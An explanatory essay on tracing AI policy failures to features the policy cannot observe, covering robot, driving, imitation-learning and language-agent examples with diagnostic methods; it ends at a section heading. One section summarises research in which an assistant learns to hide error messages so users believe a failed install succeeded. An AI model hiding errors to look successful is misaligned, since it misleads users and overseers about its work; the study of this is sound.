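# Explaining an AI policy's failures by what it cannot observe

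## What it means for a policy not to see something

In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system turns the information it receives into actions. A driving system's policy takes in camera images and speed readings and outputs steering and braking. Engineers train this rule rather than writing it by hand, either by rewarding good outcomes (reinforcement learning) or by having it copy human demonstrations (imitation learning). A trained policy can be very good at its job and still fail every time a certain kind of situation comes up, sometimes because it did not receive the fact that should have changed its action. Someone who knows which fact is missing may be able to predict where the next failure will come and step in. Experiments can partly answer whether a given failure has this cause and whether it helps the person in charge to hear about it. Researchers in robotics, machine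 learning and driving have each worked on parts of these questions.

The state is the actual situation, including every detail that affects what happens next. The observation is everything the policy receives as input when it acts, including any memory it keeps. A policy "sees" whatever its observation contains, which may include sounds and typed instructions as well as camera images. When the observation leaves out part of the state, the environment is partially observable. The standard mathematical model of such an environment, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), describes how states follow from earlier states and actions, and includes a rule for which observation each state produces. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning in POMDPs, gives two causes of partial observability. Sensors may cover only part of the environment, so that several states produce the same reading,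 or they may be noisy, so that one state produces different readings at different moments. Taking another reading often helps with noise but can't reveal a fact that the sensors never pick up.

A fact the policy cannot observe is an unobserved feature if it bears on the right action or the outcome. Situations that differ only in unobserved features are indistinguishable states. As *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) formalises it, a policy must make the same decision whenever the sequence of observations so far is the same. This is true almost by definition, however capable the policy is, because a function gives only one output for each input.

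The word "sequence" matters because a feature absent from the current camera frame may still be inferred from earlier observations. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, describes an agent trying to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. A fixed rule for "hall", such as always going east, takes an infinite number of steps on average. Choosing at random, going east about 60% of the time and west about 40%, gets the agent out eventually. The survey's general remedy is memory. The agent can use a record of its earlier moves and observations to tell which hall it is in.

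*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that shaped this subject. An agent learns to drive in a simulator that teaches turning and stopping but contains no ambulances or fire trucks. On a real road, near an ambulance, it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. The agent's representation does not distinguish a road with an ambulance from a road without one, so more hours in the simulator cannot teach it the difference. A blind spot is an observation for which the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that produce it. The paper also warns against updating the policy after each mistake, because whatever the agent learns to do near the ambulance, it will also do on the empty road.

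### The arithmetic of a missing feature

In this invented example, objects come down a belt one at a time in random order, and a robot either collects each one or lets it pass. Collecting a green object earns 1, collecting a red one loses 3, and letting an object pass earns nothing. Four in five objects are green. The robot's camera is black and white, and nothing else about an object indicates its colour.

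If the robot collects everything, it earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per object on average. If it avoids everything, it earns 0. Choosing between the two at random earns an amount in between, so randomness doesn't help here, although it helped the agent in the hall. With colour vision, the robot would collect only the green objects and earn 0.8. This is 0.6 more per object than it earns by collecting everything, because it avoids the average penalty of 0.2 × 3 for red objects.

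Training helps up to a point. A robot that happened to meet several red objects early on might have learned to avoid everything, and more experience would correct that and bring it up to 0.2. After that, a million more objects would only make its estimate that collecting is worth 0.2 more precise, and a larger network would not help either. The robot is already doing the best it can with the input it receives, so it will keep picking up red objects for as long as it runs.

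The blind policy acts as if the object in front of it is green. This is its implicit assumption, the value of an unobserved feature that its behaviour presupposes. The assumption depends on frequencies and costs. If red objects made up more than a quarter of the belt, collecting would lose money on average and the best blind policy would avoid everything, so its error would be refusing good objects instead of taking bad ones. Implicit assumptions can also come from a teacher. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a human expert who steers around an obstacle that the robot learner does not observe. The robot learns the detour and makes it even when nothing is in the way.

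In real environments, unlike on this belt, unobserved features usually leave traces in what a policy does observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that reads weather reports with no measurement of sunshine but can still make a decent guess at it from the other measurements. An observed feature that partly stands in for an unobserved one is a proxy. The invented robot would have a proxy if half the objects came from each of two suppliers whose boxes differed in shape, and 95% of the first supplier's goods were green but only 65% of the second's. It could then collect from the first (0.8 per object) and ignore the second (0), for an average of 0.4, which closes a third of the gap. Relying on the proxy also creates a new way to fail, because if the suppliers swapped stock, the same policy would earn −0.2, worse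 than collecting blindly, and nothing in its input would show the change.

### Three failures that look alike from outside

The ambulance example is slightly artificial, because a present-day car with cameras does receive an image of the ambulance. If the car drives on anyway, the diagnosis "it cannot see ambulances" may be wrong, and so may the remedy based on it.

Three versions of the belt robot could all collect red objects for different reasons. The first has the black-and-white camera. The second has a colour camera, but an early stage of its processing discards colour. In the third, colour information survives throughout the network but has too little influence on the arm. An onlooker could not tell the three apart, but only the first has an observational limit in the strict sense.

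The second kind of failure appears in work on visual encoders, the networks that convert camera images into numbers for a robot's controller. These encoders typically describe an image patch by patch. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) replaced the patches of each camera view with their average and retrained the same controller on the result. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, success fell from 32.28% to 9.94% with one encoder (DINOv2) and from 31.22% to 6.44% with another (DINOv3). Performance dropped in 23 of the 24 pairings of encoder and task tested. An average can still show the kind of scene while losing the local detail that a gripper needs. This is the second kind of failure if the policy includes the encoder, because the system received that detail from the camera and then discarded it. If the policy is only the controller, the detail never reached it, and the failure is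 of the first kind.

That choice of boundary is useful in practice because it groups the failures that training can repair. When the same researchers trained encoder and controller jointly, on the same kinds of images as before, all ten pairings of encoder and benchmark improved, though unevenly. On a second benchmark, RoboTwin, one encoder rose from 50.00% to 76.06%, while DINOv2 rose only from 49.39% to 51.61%. By contrast, training cannot recover the colors that a robot's black-and-white camera does not record.

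Evidence for the third kind comes from robots that take instructions in words. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four trained policies by leaving the scene unchanged and changing the instruction to name a different object, also visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On physical robots, two of the policies completed the old task in 74.2% and 90.8% of trials, and the new one in 5.8% and 3.3%.

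The instruction did get through to the network. Linear probes (simple classifiers fitted to a network's internal activity) recovered the newly named object with high accuracy. Language also affected behaviour. On the same set of simulated tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut one policy's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues point to training data in which a given scene nearly always comes with the same task, so that a policy can succeed by recognising the scene. A probe shows only that an outside tool can read the information, not that the policy's own later stages can use it. But *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which traces how changes in wording affect the computation inside one of these policies, likewise finds information inside the network that the policy's default behaviour does not fully reflect.

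An operator might deal with any of the three belt robots in the short term by removing the red objects, but the longer-term remedies differ. The first robot needs a colour sensor or a person at the belt, and its operator should be told that it cannot register colour. A new camera would not help the second robot, whose encoder needs changing or retraining. It would be false to say that this robot has no access to colour, even though it acts colour-blind until the encoder is fixed. The third robot's operator should be warned that in a familiar scene it may be doing its usual job instead of the one just requested, so it is useful to check which object the arm is heading for. Repeating the instruction louder or more clearly is unlikely to help, but training on scenes that allow several tasks might, as might intervening directly on the network's internal activity. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models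 Understand Instructions?* cites a method called COAST, which uses this kind of intervention to draw out task knowledge that a policy has but does not act on by default.

When a system takes in whole images or free text, it is easy to claim that it "cannot see" something, but showing that this is true takes work.

### Why a person could help, and why people often misjudge

Where a policy really cannot observe something, a person's main advantage is that they can observe different things. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a person or system an oracle if it can observe the missing features and can judge or correct the policy's actions. An oracle need not be wiser than the policy, and may just have a different sensor. In their example, lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers three-dimensional shape but no colour, and a camera does the reverse. The operator, meaning whoever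 uses or supervises the system and can override it, is often an oracle without any equipment. Someone who lifts each red object off the belt before the hypothetical robot reaches it adds 0.6 per object, minus something for the time spent standing there.

The policy cannot be relied on to request help near the ambulance, because its input there is the same as its input on the empty road. Any measure of confidence computed from that input is therefore the same in both places.

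The operator therefore needs to know both that there is an ambulance and that the car does not register ambulances. The operator can see or hear the ambulance, but has to learn about the car's limitation from experience with it or from an observational-limit explanation, which states what the policy cannot observe and when that will cause it to make mistakes. Such an explanation is meant to produce appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

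Without such knowledge, people tend to use their own senses as a model. Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, showed people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in which someone moved a ball from one container to another behind a curtain. An eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms viewers glanced at just before the robot pointed to where the ball was supposed to be. When the curtain was opaque, 11 of 13 usable glances went to the arm on the side of the ball's original container, as if viewers assumed that the robot, like a person, could not see through the cloth. When the containers made noises that revealed the switch, the researchers interpreted all eight usable glances as consistent with a belief that the robot had heard the ball move. When the curtain was transparent, so that a person would have seen the switch, the glances split six to four, which is no better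 than chance. The robot in the videos in fact had no working vision. The numbers are small because most of the 30 viewers in each condition gave no usable glance. People may more readily assume that a robot shares the limits of their senses than that it shares their abilities.

Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) point out in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* that people have a field of view of over 180 degrees, while a robot's camera typically covers less than 60 (Pepper's covers 54.4). In an earlier experiment of theirs, a robot was tidying the middle of a table when a person at the right-hand end asked it to pass a cup at the left-hand end, outside its view. Participants assumed the robot could see the cup and expected it to hand the cup over. This limit is temporary, since the robot could turn its head. But if it turns the wrong way first, the person is puzzled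 and wants an explanation, which they wouldn't have needed if they had known how narrow its view was.

A robot's appearance is a poor guide to what it can see. People can't tell from Pepper's large eyes that its field of view is 54 degrees. In a later article, *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, Thellman and Ziemke argue that the difficulty of judging what a robot does and does not know about its surroundings is peculiar to social robotics. The ambulance example suggests that the difficulty also arises with any machine whose inputs its users have never had reason to think about.

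### When the human is the one who cannot see

The term "partial observability" also covers the opposite case, where the policy sees the full state but its human evaluators see only part of it, so the two are easy to confuse. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies policies trained on the preferences of such evaluators. In its example, an AI assistant tries to install software for a user and the installation fails. In one run the error message appears on the screen. In another the assistant has redirected it to where the user will not see it. A user who assumes that no error message means success prefers the second run, and training on that preference teaches the assistant to hide errors. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such training can produce policies that inflate their apparent performance, sacrifice actual performance to make a good impression,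 or both.

Friedl and colleagues define a variable as "observable" or "latent" only relative to a particular agent at a particular decision. Neptune, for example, was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. The researchers study how to get a system to report honestly on what is latent for its questioners, and they prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee this, even when the feedback during training is perfect.

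The user of the software assistant needs a way to find out what the assistant did, which is a problem of getting information out of a machine that has it. The colour-blind robot lacks the information, so making it more honest would not save any red objects. Its operator needs a correct account of what its input leaves out. A user and a coding assistant can face both problems at once. The assistant may have an error log in its input that the user never opens, while the user knows of a change on another team that nobody has typed into the assistant.

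## Testing whether missing information caused a failure

To tell the three belt robots apart, we need evidence about what information the policy received and what it would have done with more. The easiest evidence to get comes from logs of past behaviour, so it makes sense to check them before retraining anything.

### Same input, different right action

The test is to search the logs for a matched pair, meaning two situations that gave the policy the same input but called for different actions. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) shows how such pairs arise in medical records. In its example, doctors give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else, but the database omits blood pressure. The records therefore include patients who look identical but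 received different treatments. A policy fitted to these records can do no better than always choosing Treatment B, which is wrong for every patient with low blood pressure.

The same records would fit a hospital where Treatment B is right for everyone and the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues point out that choosing between the two explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the doctors. With a policy already in use, an oracle can often decide between them by examining both situations and judging whether each action would have been unacceptable in the other. For example, two drivers may pass an obstacle on different sides without either being wrong, in which case the difference in their logs comes from habit rather than a missing fact.

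Camera images are almost never identical, so in practice one searches for nearly equal inputs, and the result depends on how distance is measured. Benac and colleagues rescale every feature before comparing records so that variables with large values don't dominate the distance. That doesn't solve the problem for images. A distant traffic light takes up only a few pixels, so two frames that differ only in its colour will count as nearly equal even though the camera recorded the difference. Measuring distance inside the network can be worse. The patch averaging in *HIVE-Bench* would make many scenes look alike even when the camera had recorded the difference between them, and a fault in the encoder would then be wrongly attributed to the sensor.

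A simulator allows a stricter version of this test. The tester changes only the suspected feature, logs everything that reaches the policy, including its memory, and compares the two logs. If they are identical, the feature did not reach the policy. If they differ, some information about the feature did, and the tester still has to determine whether it is clear enough to act on and whether the policy uses it. The test would rule out missing information for the robots that Jiang and colleagues tested, because the new instruction was in their input.

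Finding no matching pair is weaker evidence than finding one, because the data may not include the situations that would form a pair. The driving agent in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' example trained in a simulator without ambulances, so its training logs contain no road with an ambulance to compare with an empty road. The search needs data from the environment where the policy is deployed.

### Supplying the suspected variable

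If matched pairs suggest that colour is missing, the next step is to give the policy the colour, retrain it and measure the gain. This is easy in a simulator, where the true state is available. On a real machine, a person can enter the colour by hand during the test. The gain also measures the value of the missing feature, which for the colour-blind robot was 0.6 per object.

Some gain might come merely from having more inputs, so the test needs a control. Benac and colleagues provide one in their study of intensive-care records. A standard model that received only the time elapsed matched 54.79% of the clinicians' actions. Adding clinical variables with little predictive value raised this to 55.24%, while adding all the recorded variables raised it to 63.22%. A tester who suspects only one variable could run a similar control by retraining the policy with that variable's values shuffled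 at random between episodes, since any gain that remains does not come from the variable's content.

Even a gain that passes this control does not prove that the variable caused a particular failure. Two of the belt robots have colour cameras, yet they too would improve if given a separate signal for "red", because the signal would bypass the encoder that discards colour or be easier for the network to use. The gain shows that the policy lacked usable information about colour, but only the comparison of raw inputs shows whether the camera failed to record it.

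The added variable may also be a proxy, as the shape of the suppliers' boxes was. Time is probably a proxy in the cancer-treatment simulator that Benac and colleagues used, where a standard model can match 87.87% of the expert's decisions from the time step alone. The simulated patients are mostly of one type, so their disease and treatment follow much the same course. Someone who added time to a policy and saw it improve might conclude that time itself determines treatment. To separate a feature from its proxy, one has to find or create cases where one changes without the other.

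The improvement from retraining a policy with the missing variable is an average over many trials, but an investigator usually wants to explain a single failure. A driving policy can improve because it now handles fog, even if the collision under investigation had to do with a worn brake. The best available check is to reconstruct the failed situation and run the retrained policy in it twice, once with the added variable at its true value and once with it at the value implicit in the old policy's behavior. If the policy acts correctly only with the true value, that is strong evidence that the missing information caused the failure. The evidence still comes from a different policy, since retraining changes more than one thing. It is much stronger if the original failure also belongs to a matched pair, because then the policy that failed could not have told the two situations apart.

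### When the policy has too many inputs

Adding a missing variable to the policy's inputs may not improve its performance even if the lack of that variable contributed to the failure. The training data may contain too few cases where the variable matters, or the policy may have learned to rely on another cue. Reliance on another cue could also explain the failure on its own, because irrelevant inputs can mislead a policy that has all the information it needs.

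In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied systems that learn a reward function from judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better, then train a policy on that reward. The researchers made sure that the input contained everything needed to work out the true reward, and supplied 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. The learned rewards predicted preferences in new test data with 93% to 98% accuracy, but policies trained on them did much worse than policies trained on the true reward. A robot arm reached its target in 10% of trials rather than 83%, a robot meant to scratch an itch succeeded in 1% rather than 97%, and a robot that fed a patient with a spoon succeeded in 60% rather than 99%.

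In nearly all the feeding robot's training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward therefore increased as the signed distance between spoon and mouth fell, when it should have used the absolute distance. A spoon behind the patient's head has a negative signed distance, so it scored better than feeding. Both distances come from the same input, so an extra sensor would not have removed the confusion.

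For the reaching arm, Tien and colleagues removed inputs instead of adding them. The true reward on that task depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, not on the arm's joint angles or speeds. Removing these distracting inputs improved performance drastically, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse the arm did. Removing inputs is a useful complement to the added-variable test because if a policy improves when it receives less information, the original failure was probably not caused by a lack of it. These experiments used learned rewards, so the size of the effect need not carry over to policies that copy demonstrations directly. In either case, predicting held-out data very well doesn't guarantee a policy that works, so an added variable should be judged by how the policy behaves when it runs.

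### Comparing policies with and without memory

One can test whether a policy could infer a missing fact from the recent past by training two versions, one with a record of earlier observations and one without, and comparing their performance. Memory would help the office agent looking for the printer a great deal, but it wouldn't help the colour-blind belt robot, since earlier objects carry no information about the colour of the next one.

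If adding memory improves the policy's performance, the system's earlier inputs contained evidence of the missing fact, but the policy had access to too little of that history. This suggests a fix that doesn't require a new sensor. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the inputs may never have contained that evidence, the memory may have been too short to reach it, or the policy may not have learned to use what it remembered.

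Adding memory can also make a policy worse. Tien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which extra information hurt imitation learners, and one of these traced the problem to noise in the expert's actions that persists over time. If a demonstrator hesitates for several frames, the last action predicts the next one well, so a policy with memory may learn to repeat its previous action. A drop in performance when memory is added therefore doesn't show that the past was irrelevant. Another useful test is to run the policy with histories from other episodes. If it performs just as well with those, any improvement from adding memory did not come from the information in the histories.

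*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison. It tests an agent, built around a language model, that changes records in a business system whose replies leave out many side effects. The agent keeps a running record of the current task and a separate list of hidden rules that it learned beforehand. With both, it completed 15 of 20 test tasks (75%) without breaking company policy. It completed 13 (65%) without the running record, though it still had a short history of its actions, and 8 (40%) without the list of rules. The larger drop without the rules fits the principle that memory can preserve only what the replies contained, but 20 tasks are too few to measure either effect precisely.

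### Demonstrators who saw more than the robot

A policy that copies human demonstrations can lack information the demonstrator used, because she acts on everything she can see, while the training data contain only what the robot's sensors recorded. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) gives the example of an operator who decides when to close the gripper by looking from the side. If the robot's only camera is in front and its view is blocked, the recorded images don't show why the gripper closes.

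The team tested this with a two-armed robot that had to pick up a block with the nearer hand and put it somewhere else. The block lay outside the camera's initial view. Operators recorded three sets of demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned the same pretrained policy, π0.5, separately on each set. In the first set, the operators stood in the room, saw the block directly and reached for it. In the second, they had only the robot's view but already knew where the block was, and they reached without looking for it. In the third, they again had only the robot's view, and made the robot lean over and find the block before choosing a hand.

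| How the operators demonstrated | Policy chose the right arm | Policy picked and placed the block |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the scene directly | 50% | 33% |
| Robot's view, location known in advance | 53% | 40% |
| Robot's view, searched before choosing | 100% | 60% |

Choosing an arm at random would be right half the time, so the policies trained to imitate operators who did not search had learned nothing useful about which arm to use. Restricting operators to the robot's cameras made almost no difference while they could still rely on prior knowledge. Arm choice improved when the demonstrations showed the deciding fact on camera before the operator chose an arm. Each figure is based on 30 trials. Searching improved arm choice by 47 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 64 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

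We can learn little about individual failures from a gain in the success rate. In the last column, for example, success rose from 40% to 60% when operators searched first. If searching never spoiled a trial that would otherwise have succeeded, it prevented 20 of every 60 failures, but we can't tell which ones from the percentages. With 30 trials per condition, the 20-point difference could also be partly or wholly due to luck. The policy that always chose the right arm still failed in 40% of its trials, so something other than the choice of arm must have caused those failures.

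The Maniformer team recommends checking for missing information during data collection by having operators control the robot remotely through its own cameras. An operator who sees only what the policy will see tends to notice when the images give no basis for a decision. When the block is out of view, the remedy is to demonstrate the search for it as well, and to keep the earlier images that the choice depends on.

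Other faults in demonstrations can look like the effects of hidden information. The Maniformer team found that policies trained on demonstrations with inefficient detours, such as those an operator makes when the video lags behind the robot, kept about 90% of the extra path length. A robot that swings wide when nothing is in its way may therefore have learned from someone avoiding an obstacle the robot could not observe, as in Osa and colleagues' example, or from someone struggling with the controls. In another of the team's experiments, a robot whose joint sensors had the wrong zero point failed in all 30 trials, although no camera view was missing. Calibration is therefore worth checking before looking for a missing feature.

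Imitation can sometimes succeed despite a hidden variable. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, in work from 2020 and 2021 that Benac and colleagues summarise, established conditions under which a learner can still imitate a demonstrator who saw more. Ruan and colleagues extended the analysis in 2023 to imitation that uses rewards. These results start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. Someone has to draw this graph, and the guarantees depend on its accuracy. Roughly speaking, a hidden variable that affects only the demonstrator's choices is harmless, because the learner can copy the overall mix of choices and do equally well. A variable that affects both the choice and its result can cause imitation to fail. For example, if the colour-blind robot collected objects at random at the 80% rate of a person with normal vision, it would earn 0.16 per object, less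 than it gets by collecting everything.

### Measuring how much a record leaves out

Sometimes the demonstrations cannot be recorded again and nobody has a particular missing variable in mind. Benac and colleagues developed Minimum-Perturbation IRL for this situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded decisions, which is a numerical statement of goals under which those decisions make sense. In the blood-pressure example, ordinary IRL would imply that the doctors prefer Treatment B and often act against that preference. The new method instead assumes that the doctors knew what they were doing, and searches for the smallest amount of extra information that would make their actions look optimal.

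Let xₙₜ be what the record contains at step t of episode n, and let aₙₜ be the expert's action at that step. The method gives each episode an extra quantity zₙ, which stands for everything relevant that the record omitted. If π* is the best policy for the inferred reward, the problem is to

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σₙ,ₜ ‖aₙₜ − π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)‖ ≤ ζ.

The first sum is the total size of the additions. The second is the total mismatch between the experts' actions and the optimal ones, which must stay below a chosen tolerance ζ. The method reduces to ordinary IRL when every zₙ is zero, and ordinary IRL cannot bring the mismatch below a certain level. If ζ is zero, zₙ could list every action in the episode, which would explain nothing. The aim is to find much smaller additions that still explain the behaviour well.

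When searching for the smallest zₙ, a model could shrink zₙ to almost nothing and multiply its effect on the reward to compensate. Benac and colleagues prevent this by fixing the form of the term that zₙ adds to the reward. Each zₙ raises or lowers the reward for particular actions in small regions of the recorded data, by an amount directly proportional to its size. The size of zₙ therefore measures how much the reward had to change.

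The first phase of the calculation sets all the additions to zero and fits a single reward function to everybody's behaviour, as ordinary IRL does. The second phase freezes that reward and fits separate additions for each episode, with a penalty on their size instead of the strict constraint above. Another penalty keeps the model's predictions nearly unchanged wherever the additions are zero. Any improvement in the second phase therefore has to come from the additions and reflect something the recorded data could not have explained.

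Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, the cancer simulator, and records of how intensive-care clinicians treated low blood pressure. In the two simulations, they knew which information they had hidden.

| Data | What the learner received | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with additions | Average size of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position only | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
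| Navigation, two linked choices | Position only | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent choices | Position only | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All features but one | 93.73% | 97.68% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.72% | 97.17% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.87% | 96.26% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.22% | 89.41% | 5.63 |
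| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive features | 55.24% | 90.66% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.79% | 90.21% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the regions where the expert turns left or right according to a hidden signal. Elsewhere ordinary IRL was already almost perfect. The high match rates with additions are weak evidence on their own, because the method fits each episode's additions to that episode's actions. The sizes of the additions are more informative. In the linked task, where one hidden signal governs both turns, the additions are about as large as those for a single choice. They are larger when there are two independent signals. The additions also sorted the episodes correctly into two groups for the tasks with one signal and four for the task with two. In the cancer simulator, the additions grew as the researchers hid more. In the hospital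 data, they shrank when the learner received useful variables and hardly changed when it received weak ones. The sizes are not comparable across the three domains, which differ in their actions and in other settings of the method.

The method can also show where information is missing. In the cancer simulator, when the learner could observe only time, ordinary IRL did worst around steps 3, 9 and 22 of the 30 monthly decisions, and the largest additions appeared near those steps. A doctor could use this to decide which appointments to ask about. But the additions don't identify the missing information, which could be a blood test, a conversation with the patient's family or several things at once. Identifying it is a separate task, which methods such as the Generative Error Model address.

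The method's conclusions depend on the assumption that the experts were nearly optimal. If two clinicians treat identical patients differently out of habit, the method attributes the difference to missing information. In a sense this is right, because a record of which clinician was on duty would explain the difference, but having that record would not improve anyone's treatment. The additions of 5.63 for the full intensive-care record may reflect bedside assessments that the database lacks, as Benac and colleagues suggest, or they may partly reflect disagreement between clinicians. The hospital data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The researchers also warn that the method may be hard to apply to observations with very many dimensions, so it is probably a poor fit, for now, for policies that work from raw camera images.

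### Context that was absent and context that went unused

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads text, calls software tools and reads their output. Most of what it observes is therefore text, called its context, and an investigator can check directly whether the context contained a given fact. The added-variable test is also easy to run, because the investigator can insert the missing fact into the context and rerun the same model without retraining it. Finding the right place to look is harder, since a run may have more than a hundred steps.

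*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool that automates the search. It converts the log of a run into a structured series of steps, checks them for ten types of failure and selects the one that best explains the bad outcome. One type, "insufficient context", means that essential information was missing from the model's input, while another, "context miss", means that the agent overlooked relevant information that was present. The two differ in much the same way as a belt robot with a black-and-white camera and one that registers colour but does not act on it.

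To distinguish missing information from overlooked information, AgentScope finds the steps where the agent claims to lack information, using phrases such as "cannot be determined". A language model then checks whether the information appears earlier in the log. The verdict is "insufficient context" if it is absent and "context miss" if it is present.

This method starts from the agent reporting that it lacks information, so it can miss gaps the agent hasn't detected. The coding assistant that nobody told about another team's change, for example, would have no reason to report one. AgentScope separately checks for ambiguous requests that the agent acted on without asking for clarification, which will catch some of these gaps, but only where the wording of the request shows that something is missing.

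To validate AgentScope, Bi and colleagues introduced failures of known types at known steps into successful runs and checked the results by hand, which produced 303 test cases. AgentScope identified the exact step in 28% to 35% of cases and the type of failure in 42% to 46%, depending on the language model it used and whether it received the correct solution to the task. A language model asked to read the whole log at once identified the step in 2% to 4% of cases and the type in 18% to 21%. The score for type is lenient because it counts a case as correct if any of the types the tool flagged was right. It also pools all ten types, so it doesn't show how accurately the tool detects missing context. Given these results, a verdict of "insufficient context" is a suggestion about where to look, and a person should then search the log for the supposedly missing fact.

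Even when information was missing, it may not have caused the failure. Bi and colleagues discuss a run from an existing collection of failures in which a web-browsing agent retrieved a page of search results without extracting the details it needed. The people who labelled the run marked this as the mistake, but the agent could still have recovered at that point. It later got stuck clicking the same page repeatedly, and the run ended when a content filter triggered an error. Supplying the missing details at the start might have saved the run, but only a rerun with those details could show that.

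### Changes that no reply mentioned

An agent's context may also be complete when a task begins but go out of date as the agent works. In an example from Gao and colleagues, assigning equipment to an employee changes the equipment's priority, but the software's reply doesn't include this change. A later transfer of the same equipment breaks company policy, although it looks allowed based on everything the agent has read. Searching the log for the missing fact will not help much, since no reply contained it.

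Their method, WorldAbduct, has a language model read the log after a run for indirect signs, focusing on facts that could change whether an action is allowed. If a marker on a record was off before a series of actions and on afterwards, and no reply reported the change, one of those actions may have caused it. The model proposes a rule, such as "assigning equipment raises its priority". A second agent then tests the rule by trying actions in a fresh copy of the environment, and accepts it, revises it or leaves it unresolved.

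In one case, the first guess was that the software automatically increased the cost of items above $10,000. Tests with cheaper items showed that there was no such threshold. The software changed the cost whenever someone created an item's record, and a later manual correction stayed in place. An investigator who only read the log could easily have recorded the wrong rule.

Across four language models, the agents ran 64 such tests. They accepted 50 of the proposed rules unchanged and eight after revision, and left six unresolved. Gao and colleagues then compared the 54 rules in the final lists with the benchmark's hidden workflows. They judged 49 fully correct and five partly correct. Those five described the right mechanism but missed some of the conditions under which it applies. On a separate task, finding policy violations in 50 sequences of actions, the rules raised accuracy by 10 to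 22 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers let the agent use untested rules, safe completion fell from 75% to 65%, a difference of two tasks out of 20.

These validation results are better than AgentScope's, but the conditions were more favourable. While learning the rules, the agents could inspect the database behind the software and test suspicious actions in a copy that no customer depended on. Someone investigating a live system may be able to do neither, and would then have to read the affected records before and after each action to detect the change.

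## Inferring which feature the policy cannot see

If a tester suspects that the policy lacks colour information, she can supply it and see whether the robot improves. But a real task may have dozens of candidate features, and retraining the policy for each one would take a long time. The policy's past behaviour can narrow the list. A colour-blind robot fails on red objects but rarely on green ones, whereas a robot with a loose gripper fails on both.

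*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents the Generative Error Model (GEM), a method based on this idea. An observer who knows the full situation watches an actor, either a trained policy or a person, and infers which features the actor probably cannot observe.

### How the Generative Error Model works

GEM starts from an account of how an action comes about, then uses probability theory to infer the likely causes of recorded actions.

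Suppose the true situation consists of three features: an object's distance to the side, its distance ahead and its colour. The vector b marks the hidden features, which the paper calls "blind spots". It has one entry per feature, with a 1 if the actor cannot observe the feature and a 0 if it can. For a colour-blind robot, b = (0, 0, 1). Applying b as a mask to the true situation removes the hidden features and leaves the observation o, so a red object and a green one in the same place give this robot the same o.

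The observer knows the best action for every complete situation, but not for one that is missing a feature. GEM therefore fills in a value that the actor might be assuming, which gives an implicit state s. If s contains "green", the model predicts that the robot will collect the object whatever its real colour.

The actor may still make mistakes, so GEM adds execution noise, η. The actor acts at random with probability η and otherwise takes the best action for the implicit state. This single parameter accounts for every cause of error other than a hidden feature, including carelessness, lack of practice and slow reactions.

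Given a set of recorded situations and actions, D, the probability of each combination of hidden features and noise is

P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) P(η) ∏ᵢ Σₛ P(s | oᵢ) π*(aᵢ | s, η).

Here aᵢ is the i-th recorded action, oᵢ is the masked version of the situation in which it happened, and π* is the correct policy with noise added. The sum runs over the values the actor might be assuming, and the product runs over the recorded actions. P(b) and P(η) are the observer's prior probabilities, before seeing any data. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. A computer can evaluate every combination in a small problem, but in a large one GEM alternates between drawing a plausible b for the current η and a plausible η for the current b, and counts how often each value comes up.

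It matters whether a failure comes from a hidden feature or from noise, because the two need different repairs. A new sensor or indicator can supply the hidden feature, while practice or reminders may reduce the noise.

### Two red objects on the belt

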